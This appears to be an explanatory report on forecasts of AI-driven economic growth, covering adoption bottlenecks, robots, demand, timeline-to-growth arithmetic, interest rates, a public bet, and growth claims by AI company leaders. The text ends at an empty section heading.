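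When factories switched to electricity, many at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that the big productivity gains came later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. AI could follow the same pattern. If an insurance claim takes an hour at each of five desks and waits a day between desks, AI that does all the desk work saves only five hours unless the insurer also removes the waits.

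*The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025) models production as a sequence of steps that firms group into tasks and jobs. Narrower jobs let workers specialize and reduce wage costs, but they require more coordination. AI changes which grouping is cheapest, so a firm that adds AI to its old jobs may miss much of the gain. AEI describes a study of bank employees that estimated that reassigning workers across tasks could raise total output by more than 7 percent. Managers told AEI that poor data, disconnected computer systems, difficulty measuring results and the organizational change itself slowed adoption.

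Most firms have not reached this stage. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 66 percent use AI to assist workers with their tasks and only 2 percent have cut jobs because of it. Employment tended to fall at firms that had built AI into their business functions. After the researchers accounted for this integration, workers' own use of AI was not linked to a fall in employment.

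Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years. They expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three, or less than half a percentage point a year. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found gains that varied by sector, so the effect is probably small and uneven rather than absent.

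### Building data centers

Investment can raise GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, but so far it has had little effect in the United States. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the data center boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because the country imports most of the equipment. The estimate was about 0.6 percent with the accompanying rise in share prices included.

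The American economy was also near full employment. When investment adds demand in such an economy, the Federal Reserve tends to raise interest rates, which reduces home building and other investment. A much larger boom would strengthen this effect. EconoTimes reports that in Fernández-Villaverde's model, the inflation-adjusted ten-year interest rate rises from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when automation accelerates. Few ordinary projects would be worth financing at that rate.

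GATE models the delay by making chip prices rise steeply when the world builds quickly, while the Anthropic Institute model uses the capital supply elasticity. Neither model includes the risk that investors lose confidence. Furman calculates that if the boom ended and the AI-related stock gains disappeared, GDP would lose roughly what it had gained, and would lose it faster than it gained it.

### Robots and physical work

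Automating physical work such as construction requires more than adopting AI software. Bara cites rough estimates that handling objects takes at least a hundred times as much computing as reasoning with a language model. He projects that physical work will become automatable after 92 years, assuming a workforce equivalent to half a million full-time workers. In his model, the delay would be longer for a large country.

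Robots have to become capable before mass-producing them matters. Some humanoid robots already sell for less than the $30,000 that *The AI industrial explosion* assumes (the Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 at about $16,000), but they lack the dexterity for most manual jobs. In *The messy middle*, Kinder (2026) thinks a world where AI and robots do essentially all human work is further away than Silicon Valley assumes, though she says nobody knows when it will come.

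Once capable robots exist, factories still have to make enough of them. About 38 percent of American workers, roughly 60 million people, work outside the office and professional jobs that are exposed to AI in the Anthropic Institute model. If robots could work around the clock, about 12 million would supply the same number of hours. If factories made 100,000 robots in the first year and doubled output every year, they would need almost seven years to build that many. For comparison, factories worldwide installed about 540,000 industrial robots of all kinds in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

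Money would be a smaller obstacle. Twelve million robots would cost $360 billion at $30,000 each, and even at $200,000 each the total would be $2.4 trillion, less than a tenth of a year's American GDP. Production at this pace would have to begin by about 2034 to finish by 2041, 15 years from now. This estimate is optimistic, since robots need repairs and people don't want some work, such as roofing, done at night.

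### Finding buyers

People who lose their jobs to AI may be unable to buy what the machines produce. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out when this would shrink the economy. In his simplest model, firms produce only what people want to buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − fraction of extra income that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners of capital spend 20 cents. If labor receives 60 percent of income, people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar, and baseline spending of 38, which doesn't depend on income, supports output of 100. AI then cuts labor's share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. Baseline spending rises only to 40 because people already have most of what they want. Average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output drops to 52, although the economy could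 produce far more than before.

The result depends heavily on how much demand rises when prices fall. If baseline spending rose by half in the same example, the labor share could fall to 33 percent before output shrank, or to about 6 percent if spending doubled.

The simplest version of Imas's model also assumes that savings never become investment. When he adds investment, firms must invest more than half of output to prevent a slump, which he considers unrealistic. Yet households in Korinek and Suh's model save 56 percent of output, and the economy grows by 18 percent a year. High saving can therefore cause either a slump or a boom, depending on whether firms expect new machines to be profitable.

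Imas himself thinks a shrinking economy is unlikely, because people find new things to want and governments would act before incomes collapsed. He suggests a public investment fund that gives every citizen a stake they cannot sell. EconoTimes reports that Fernández-Villaverde estimates it would cost at most a fifth of GDP to temporarily keep consumption on trend for households without savings. That is expensive but affordable in an economy growing by more than 10 percent a year. Imas still expects weak demand to push growth toward the lower end of current forecasts.

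### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

In September 2026, Moll and Imas combined these delays into one argument. They think AI's capabilities are already exploding and will keep doing so. But they argue that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of on things that still require scarce human work or materials.
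3. Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively.

Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline for rich countries, and have bet money against the fastest outcomes. Even their baseline would double incomes in about 15 years. AI would have to add two or three percentage points to annual growth, several times what executives expect at their own firms.

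Not all five assumptions are strictly necessary. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent with only about half of office and professional work automated, no physical work automated, and almost no contribution from new technology. So a short burst of double-digit growth does not require automating the whole economy or explosive research. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation with cheap machines can sustain such growth without any technological progress. In practice, though, automated research may be the only way to get capable robots soon enough.

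The assumption about cyber incidents is also too strict. An attack that permanently destroyed 5 percent of output would reduce growth that year from 15 percent to about 9 percent, but it would lower average growth over a decade by only about half a percentage point. Only very large or repeated attacks would keep growth in single digits for long.

The first two assumptions overlap. One threat to the second is what Moll and Imas call "messy jobs". An interview in William Blair's *The Work AI Cannot Reach* defines these as bundles of closely connected cognitive and relational tasks. If AI could do them, the economy would be closer to the full automation in the first assumption, and people would have fewer human services to spend money on. Demand for a human priest or scarce land would remain a separate problem.

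Estimating each assumption's probability separately and multiplying the results would understate the chance that all of them hold, because they tend to hold in the same futures. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI and robots become extremely capable. Each of five assumptions has a 90 percent chance of holding if they do and a 20 percent chance if they don't. Each assumption is then 41 percent likely overall, and multiplying the five probabilities gives about 1 percent. The actual chance that all five hold is almost 18 percent.

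Other links work in the opposite direction. Faster automation takes income away from likely buyers, and more capable AI can carry out worse cyberattacks. A valid multiplication would use the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones hold. The result would be the chance that all five hold. The chance of double-digit growth would be higher, because it doesn't require all five.

The case for slower growth rests mainly on the first assumption. Even if firms keep adopting AI at the current pace, they also have to use it far more deeply, and sustained double-digit growth would probably require robots within a few years.

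### Replies to the argument

Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, AI could speed up its own adoption. AI agents can clean up data and connect old computer systems, which would address two of the obstacles managers named. They are less able to change a licensing law or persuade staff to accept the abolition of their department. The Conversable Economist lists such organizational and political change among the weak links that could limit growth.

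New firms could also replace those that adapt slowly. In its account of the debate over AI and jobs, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the concern that competition from firms built around AI could accelerate layoffs elsewhere. Yotzov and colleagues find more AI use at younger firms. But new firms start small. If they produced 1 percent of output today and grew 60 percent a year faster than the rest, they would need almost ten years to produce half of output.

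The GATE results are a different kind of reply, because the three frictions that Potlogea and Ho added slowed growth less than they had expected. Two of those frictions, workers who cannot change tasks and uncertain investors, correspond roughly to parts of the second and third assumptions. The model includes no adoption delay and no robots, so it does not test the first assumption.

Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks. Coey suggests that inventors could instead focus on the tasks that hold back output most. That focus would weaken the bottlenecks created by the second assumption, especially if AI did the inventing.

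Rapid change also has precedents. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu points out that countries catching up with richer ones have grown at double-digit rates many times. Their growth shows that firms and workers can adapt to new technology at that speed. But these countries could copy machines and ways of working that richer countries already used, while the first country to automate its economy would have to invent its own.

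### What GDP misses

GDP measures what people pay for, so it can leave out much of the benefit people get from AI. Suppose a man pays an accountant $300 to prepare his tax return one year and prepares it himself with a free chatbot the next. If the accountant finds other work worth $300, GDP stays the same, even though the economy now provides both the tax return and the other work.

Services that become much cheaper cause a related measurement problem. Suppose lawyers draw up 1,000 contracts at $1,000 each, then AI cuts the price to $100 and people buy 3,000. Spending falls from $1 million to $300,000. Statisticians will record a tripling of real output if they treat an AI contract as the same service as a lawyer's, but may record only the drop in spending if they treat it as a new product.

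Even when statisticians measure prices correctly, a service that becomes very cheap has little weight in later GDP growth. *On Not Feeling the AGI* gives the example of farming, which once made up about half of American GDP and now makes up a couple of percent, despite enormous gains in productivity. GDP also leaves out the difference between what a service is worth to people and what they pay for it.

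In *Import AI 459*, Clark finds it impossible to reconcile AI's abilities with normal-looking economic data. He was discussing a paper Korinek co-wrote on where AI appears in GDP statistics. Measurement problems probably explain part of the mismatch, but the surveys of executives suggest that limited use of AI explains more. Most executives saw no productivity gain in their own firms, where they could have noticed one without GDP statistics.

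The gap between actual and measured output would also have to be very large to hide double-digit growth. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year while official figures showed 2 percent, the figures would leave out more than half of all output after ten years. Free chatbots could not account for that much while people still spent most of their income on housing, food, transport and other things that statisticians count.

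## From AI timeline forecasts to probabilities of growth

The models described so far calculate growth from assumptions about when AI arrives and how fast it spreads. To estimate the probability of fast growth, a forecaster also has to judge how likely those assumptions are. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, provide only part of the information needed for that estimate.

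### Averaging over arrival dates

The method starts with a probability for each possible arrival year. The forecaster attaches a range of growth rates to each year, allowing for slow adoption and bottlenecks, and then averages. Statisticians call the result a mixture. The chance that growth in year t exceeds a rate x is

P(growth in t > x) = Σ P(AI arrives in T) × P(growth in t > x, given arrival in T)

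where the sum covers every arrival year T, including "never". Averaging growth itself in the same way gives mean growth.

Researchers usually convert a timeline forecast into growth probabilities with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a growth model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each run draws an arrival year from the timeline forecast, then an adoption speed, an elasticity of substitution and a capital supply elasticity, and records the growth the model produces in every year. After 10,000 runs, the fraction in which growth passed 10 percent in 2036 is the estimated probability for that year. With that many runs, random error is less than one percentage point, so almost all of the remaining error comes from the inputs.

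Drawing the inputs independently can badly distort the result, just as multiplying separate probabilities for Moll and Imas's five assumptions would. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, adoption is equally likely to be fast or slow, and double-digit growth requires both early arrival and fast adoption. The probability of double-digit growth is 25 percent if arrival and adoption are independent, 50 percent if early arrival always leads to fast adoption, and zero if early arrival always leads to slow adoption because firms are unprepared. Early arrival could slow adoption because there would be fewer data centers and robots in 2028, for example, than in 2045.

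The simulation should also keep whole growth paths. If a one-year burst of growth can happen only once, and has a 4 percent chance of happening in each of five years, the chance that it happens during those five years is 20 percent.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. A forecaster wants the distribution of growth in 2036 and considers three possible rates.

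| When AI arrives | Chance | 2% growth | 5% growth | 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2031 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 20% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Later or never | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Weighting each row by its probability and adding the results gives a 55 percent chance of 2 percent growth, a 25 percent chance of 5 percent and a 20 percent chance of 15 percent. The median is 2 percent and the mean is 5.35 percent. A newspaper could report either as the forecast, but the median leaves out the one-in-five chance of an economic upheaval, and the mean isn't the growth rate in any of the forecaster's cases.

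The next case assumes earlier arrival dates, with a 50 percent chance that AI arrives by 2031 and only a 30 percent chance that it arrives after 2036 or never. The last row of the next table keeps these dates but assumes stronger bottlenecks. If AI arrives by 2031, these bottlenecks cut the chance of 15 percent growth from 60 to 20 percent and raise the chance of 5 percent growth to 70 percent.

| Growth in 2036 | 2% | 5% | 15% | Median | Mean |
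|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dates | 55% | 25% | 20% | 2% | 5.35% |
| Earlier dates | 37% | 31% | 32% | 5% | 7.09% |
| Earlier dates, stronger bottlenecks | 37% | 51% | 12% | 5% | 5.09% |

The earlier AI arrival dates raise median growth from 2 to 5 percent, but mean growth rises by less than two percentage points. If bottlenecks are also stronger, the mean falls below its original value, even though AI probably arrives sooner. People who agree on AI timelines can therefore have very different growth forecasts if they disagree about bottlenecks.

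Earlier arrival of transformative AI can also reduce growth in a particular year. If AI raises the level of output once and the resulting burst of growth is over by 2035, growth in 2036 will be ordinary.

### What the timelines are forecasting

Published timelines cannot go directly into the formula because they forecast different events. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Legg's co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, but Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. As a test, he has suggested asking whether an AI that knew only the physics of 1911 could discover general relativity.

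The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a much stricter definition of AGI in its April and May 2026 survey. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

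| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Typical human cognitive abilities | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range | Within two to three years |
| Metaculus users, April 2026 | First "general AI system" | Median of 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than top professionals at non-physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
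| Computer scientists, 2023 | Better than people at every cognitive and physical task | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |

Legg's figure and the experts' figure are compatible. Only the computer scientists' forecast, which O'Neill and colleagues report, explicitly covers all physical work, and it comes closest to the event that Korinek and Suh's model requires. Using Legg's date in their model would mean assuming that construction and nursing are automated as soon as AI matches a typical person at desk work.

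The 2050 median also depends on a condition that is easy to miss. The typical expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gave 2050 as the median year if that happened. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 40 percent by 2050. The same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, so the year with an even chance is in the late 2050s. Putting 2050 into a simulation as an ordinary median would bring AGI forward by seven or eight years. (These figures combine typical answers, so they are approximate.)

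Assuming that fast growth starts when AGI arrives is another error. Under the institute's definition, AGI could exist while a machine still cost five times as much as the worker it might replace, so few firms would have reason to switch. If the machine's cost halved every year, it would take more than two years to match the worker's. Adoption takes further time. In one case from the previous section, AI doubles output and its use takes ten years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Growth is still just under 5 percent when use reaches 10 percent, five years before growth peaks. A 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028 is therefore compatible with almost no chance of double-digit growth in 2028.

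Early dates are still worth testing. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. The panel's median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 percent success, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd's comparison covers only what AI can do, so it does not give a similar reason to think that forecasts of AI's economic effects were too low.

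### Running the public's answers through a model

Korinek and colleagues converted people's expectations about AI into growth figures. In August 2026 they surveyed 10,980 American adults, asking each about either 2027 or 2030. They asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from routine emails to a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and how widely people would use it. They also asked how much time AI saves, whether it would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs.

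The economists turned each person's answers into inputs for the Anthropic Institute model. For example, someone who expected AI to manage seven of the eight tasks by 2030 was assigned an affected share of 52 percent. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030, the median projected growth rate for that year was 5.3 percent, and the middle half of the projections ranged from 3 to 10 percent.

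That range shows how much people disagree. It isn't a probability distribution for growth, because each person gave a single set of answers and no measure of their own uncertainty. A quarter of the sample gave answers that imply growth of 10 percent or more, but this doesn't mean the public sees a 25 percent chance of it. The method does have one advantage over independent draws, which is that the model used each person's answers together. If people who expect more capable AI also expect wider use, the results reflect that.

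Some of the questions also fit the model poorly. The time-savings question was about today's AI, but the model uses the answers as the productivity gain in 2030. People may also judge AI differently when they think about their own jobs. Answers to the eight-task question implied that AI could do 71 percent of the work in cognitive occupations by 2030, but the median worker in those occupations expected it to handle tasks that take up 27 percent of their own hours. Using 27 percent would reduce the affected share of all work from 44 to 17 percent, less than in the modest scenario, and would cut AI's direct effect on productivity by about 60 percent. The growth results also exclude anyone who answered "not sure" to one of the five questions.

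### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

Another approach is to ask people directly for probabilities and conditional growth rates. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on the questions.

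The economists considered three scenarios for AI abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, which makes the rapid scenario more demanding than the institute's definition of AGI. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent.

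| Median growth per year | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI professionals | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts already include the chance of rapid progress, so adding 14 percent of the rapid scenario's extra growth would count that chance twice. If medians could be averaged like means, the economists' 2.5 percent forecast for 2025–2029 would be a weighted average of 3.3 percent in the rapid scenario and about 2.4 percent in the other two. Doubling the probability of rapid progress would then raise the forecast by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the timeline has little effect on their forecast, unlike in the invented example.

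Karger and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by splitting up the variance in the forecasts. According to a passage quoted by the blogger Bayesian Investor, disagreement about AI progress accounts for only 0.3 percent of the variance in forecasts of growth to 2030, while disagreement about the effects of a given level of progress accounts for 16.1 percent. This contradicts Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about AI's abilities. Bayesian Investor, who expects much faster growth than the typical respondent, thinks he disagrees with the others about 2030 mostly because they have different views on how fast AI will spread.

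The low conditional figures are hard to reconcile with the task models, in which automating half of all tasks can multiply output several times. The survey's timing explains some of the gap. The first five-year period ends before the rapid scenario's deadline, and the second begins 15 years after it. If output quadrupled between 2030 and 2044, growth would average nearly 10 percent a year in those years but could still be ordinary in both survey periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, compares an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 under rapid progress with $43.7 trillion otherwise. That comparison assumes steady annual growth of 3.5 and 2.5 percent, so it leaves out any burst of growth between the two periods.

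Even the economists see some chance of growth above their median forecasts. Under rapid progress, their typical 90th-percentile forecast for growth in 2045–2049 is 7 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for AI professionals. The scenario probabilities don't directly measure how likely each scenario is, because the survey asked which one a panel of experts would judge the best match in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its reporting on a similar question in an earlier survey because the answers were predictions of what a panel would say.

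Forecasts for the whole century are much higher. Davidson's 2021 report gave at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth by 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds if AGI that can also do physical work arrives this century. The institute panel gives AGI an 80 percent chance, but its definition doesn't require robots. AGI that can also do physical work is presumably less likely, so multiplying the two figures, which gives a 40 percent chance of explosive growth, probably gives too high a number.

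### What interest rates should do

Financial markets offer evidence from people with money at stake. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer her more. In the simplest model,

real interest rate = ρ + η × growth of consumption

where ρ is the discount rate and η the dislike of uneven consumption, as in Korinek and Suh's growth formula. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) set ρ at 1 percent and η at 1. If people are certain of growth of 2 percent, the interest rate after inflation is 3 percent, and if they are certain of 30 percent growth, it is 31 percent. Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5 percent. They add that a serious risk of human extinction from AI would also raise interest rates, since people who may not live to spend their savings save less. They concluded that markets in 2023 did not expect transformative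 AI, safe or unsafe, within the next 30 years.

Their 30 percent example assumes fast growth is certain, and a modest chance of it raises rates much less. If everyone expected the invented example's original distribution for next year, the same model would give a one-year rate of about 6.2 percent instead of 3. If they expected it only for the tenth year from now, and 2 percent growth until then, the yield on a ten-year bond would rise by only about 0.3 points. Ordinary changes in inflation risk or government borrowing could easily hide that. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of 15 percent growth in 2036.

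The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but an office worker who expects AI to take her job may save more, which pushes rates down. Rates could also rise simply because AI companies borrow so much. In *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview, Patel (2026) raises the possibility that more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could drive up interest rates and set off a debt crisis. Such a rise would indicate that companies expect AI to be profitable, but the economy might still grow slowly.

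Growth models can fail the same test. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, growth rises by 13 percentage points, but the net return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. With η at 1, the return would have to rise to nearly 20 percent for people to keep saving normally. Korinek and colleagues plan to add this link between growth and the return on capital.

### The bet on 15 percent growth

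In August 2026 Moll bet against the philosopher William MacAskill on whether the American economy would soon grow explosively. According to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a slump doesn't count. If output fell by 10 percent and then rose by 20 percent, it would be only 8 percent above its old peak. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bettors will settle the bet using official data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and later revisions won't change the result. The stakes rise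 with consumer prices, but nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the bettors' honor.

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance higher and Moll's side puts it lower, so 20 percent need not be anyone's forecast. Money may also be worth less to MacAskill's side in a booming economy. If they were 30 percent richer and valued each dollar correspondingly less, the break-even chance would be about 25 percent. MacAskill has partly avoided this problem, because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

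The 15 percent threshold is demanding, but one published scenario exceeds it. Growth in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario is 16.6 percent in ordinary terms, or roughly 16 percent per person, so MacAskill would win at the start of 2030. If the capital supply elasticity is 1 instead of 3, growth is about 12 percent, an estimate that scales down AI's contribution in proportion to its effect on GDP. Moll would then win the bet despite double-digit growth.

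In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Alex Tabarrok says he would side with Moll. The bet seems to have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) put Moll's stake at $80,000 against $20,000 and reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson had joined Moll's.

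An older bet has the same odds but very different terms. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes how Matthew Barnett staked $1,000 against $4,000 from Ted Sanders that world output or energy use would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent before 2043. They will settle in shares of a stock market fund at their value on the day, so the stakes grow if the market booms. This protects the winner better than an adjustment for consumer prices. Barnett would also win if only energy use jumped, so the odds do not give a probability for GDP growth alone. Both bets show the terms that a few willing bettors accepted, and a large market on either question could settle on quite different odds.

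## Double-digit growth claims by AI company leaders

Unlike the bettors, leaders of AI companies rarely specify a country, a deadline and a data source when they talk about growth, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Some figures are forecasts, while others are goals or describe what would happen if a condition were met, and people who repeat the figures tend to drop these qualifications.

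### Dario Amodei: 10 to 20 percent

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic chief executive Amodei called annual growth of 20 percent in the developing world a "dream scenario" for the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century, and he thought AI could help governments make equally good decisions. The other half would come from AI-accelerated technology spreading on its own, as cell phones did. He wrote that this would not happen by default, and that he was less confident about AI raising growth than about AI inventing things.

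Amodei put income in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000 per person and thought 20 percent annual growth would raise it to China's level, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. That timeline is slightly optimistic, because income growing at that rate would reach about $12,400 after ten years and only about $5,000 after five. Population growth would make both per-person figures lower.

In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* treated sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent as plausible once AI speeds up science, according to Ojha's summary, *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. He gave a figure of 10 to 15 percent in a February *New York Times* interview that Moll and Imas cite. The same month he gave the figure as 10 to 20 percent to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and said he had already written this in *Machines of Loving Grace*. But the 20 percent in that essay was a hope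 for poor countries, which can catch up by copying richer ones in a way the United States cannot.

Amodei's estimates to Patel put the start of the fast growth somewhere between 2028 and the mid-2030s, though he did not give a date himself. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center would exist within one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, or at the very most five. Robotics would add a year or two.

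His evidence for fast adoption was Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year. It rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. He offered no growth model. He also worried that growth might reach 50 percent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, but barely change elsewhere. If those places made up a tenth of the American economy and the rest grew by 2 percent, national growth would be 6.8 percent, well below his range.

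### Jack Clark: $44 trillion by 2030

In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", a prospect he called outlandish, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). The figure almost certainly comes from the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, which puts GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2030. If so, it is the only leader's figure here based on a published model. Clark's claim is conditional, so readers can't infer from it what he expects to happen.

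In mid-2026, the American economy was producing about $31 trillion a year at 2025 prices. To reach $44 trillion by the start of 2030, it would have to grow by an average of about 10 percent a year, or about 8 percent to reach it by the end of that year. Clark did not specify whether his figure was adjusted for inflation. If it was not, and prices rise by 2.5 percent a year, real growth of 5 percent a year would be enough to reach $44 trillion by the end of 2030.

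In 2025, Clark himself forecast much lower growth. He expected 3 to 5 percent, compared with the 20 to 30 percent forecast by more enthusiastic technologists, partly because digital change meets resistance in the physical world, according to the summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. He still expected slow adoption in September 2026, so the $44 trillion figure is not evidence that he changed his mind. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent falls within his range.

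### Elon Musk: from triple digits to 4 percent

Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made both the most extreme growth claim of any company leader and one of the lowest, nine months apart. On December 24, 2025, he wrote that double-digit American growth was coming within 12 to 18 months, and that triple-digit growth was possible in about five years if "applied intelligence is proxy for economic growth, which it should be" (as reproduced by ForkLog). Official data had just shown growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, according to Stocktwits' *World’s Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months*.

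The argument depends entirely on the condition about applied intelligence. The enormous rise in computing power since the 1970s is evidence against that condition, because it did not speed up economic growth.

On September 18, 2026, Musk guessed that AI would roughly double American growth in 2027, from about 2 percent to about 4, "Maybe even more" (24/7 Wall St., *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%*, 2026). Two days earlier, the median projection from Federal Reserve officials was 2.4 percent (The News International, *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast*, 2026). Musk's December prediction could still come true by June 2027. One quarter at an annual rate of 10 percent and three at 2 percent would make a year of just under 4 percent, so the two posts are compatible, but that reading is strained, and Musk probably lowered his forecast a great deal.

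A few weeks before the second post, he spoke by video to finance ministers and central bankers of the G20 countries. He gave a "rough estimate" that AI could make the world economy 20 to 30 percent larger, adding $20 to $30 trillion of output a year, according to Yang (2026, in Chinese) for Wallstreetcn. This is an increase in the level of output, and spread over ten years it would add 2 to 3 percentage points to annual growth. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI + Robots* (2026, in Chinese) reported this as economic growth of 20 to 30 percent, which a reader could easily take for a yearly rate.

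Musk also said that AI and robots together could make the world economy more than ten times as large. He expects a billion humanoid robots within ten years, each at least five times as productive as a person. Whether they would increase output tenfold depends on which workers they are compared with. The world's 3.6 billion workers produce an average of about $31,000 each, and adding a billion robots five times as productive would multiply world output by 2.4. If the robots were five times as productive as American workers, who produce nearly $200,000 each, total output would be about ten times today's. But American workers produce so much partly because of the equipment, roads and customers around them, which the robots would also need.

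Factories would also have to build the humanoid robots. If they made 100,000 in the first year, annual production would have to grow more than 2.6-fold every year for the total to reach a billion in ten years.

In the same talk, Musk predicted that AI would be able to do essentially all digital work by the end of 2027. Together with his forecast of 4 percent growth that year, this implies long delays before AI's capabilities raise output, or strong bottlenecks. He named one bottleneck, a shortage of at least 15 gigawatts of electricity for AI chips by 2027.

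### Altman, Hassabis and Nadella

In a February 2025 interview with Patel, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI and proposed world growth of 10 percent as the real benchmark. He is often quoted for the figure, but he was not forecasting it.

The best-known growth claims by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind do not specify a growth rate. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman asked readers to imagine the price of everything from housing to food halving every two years for decades. If pay stayed the same, real incomes would grow by 41 percent a year, but he presented this as a picture of abundance and gave no date. Hassabis told *The Guardian* in 2025 that AI might be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Modelers would have to define what "bigger" measures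 before they could use that comparison in a growth model.

### Staff and former staff

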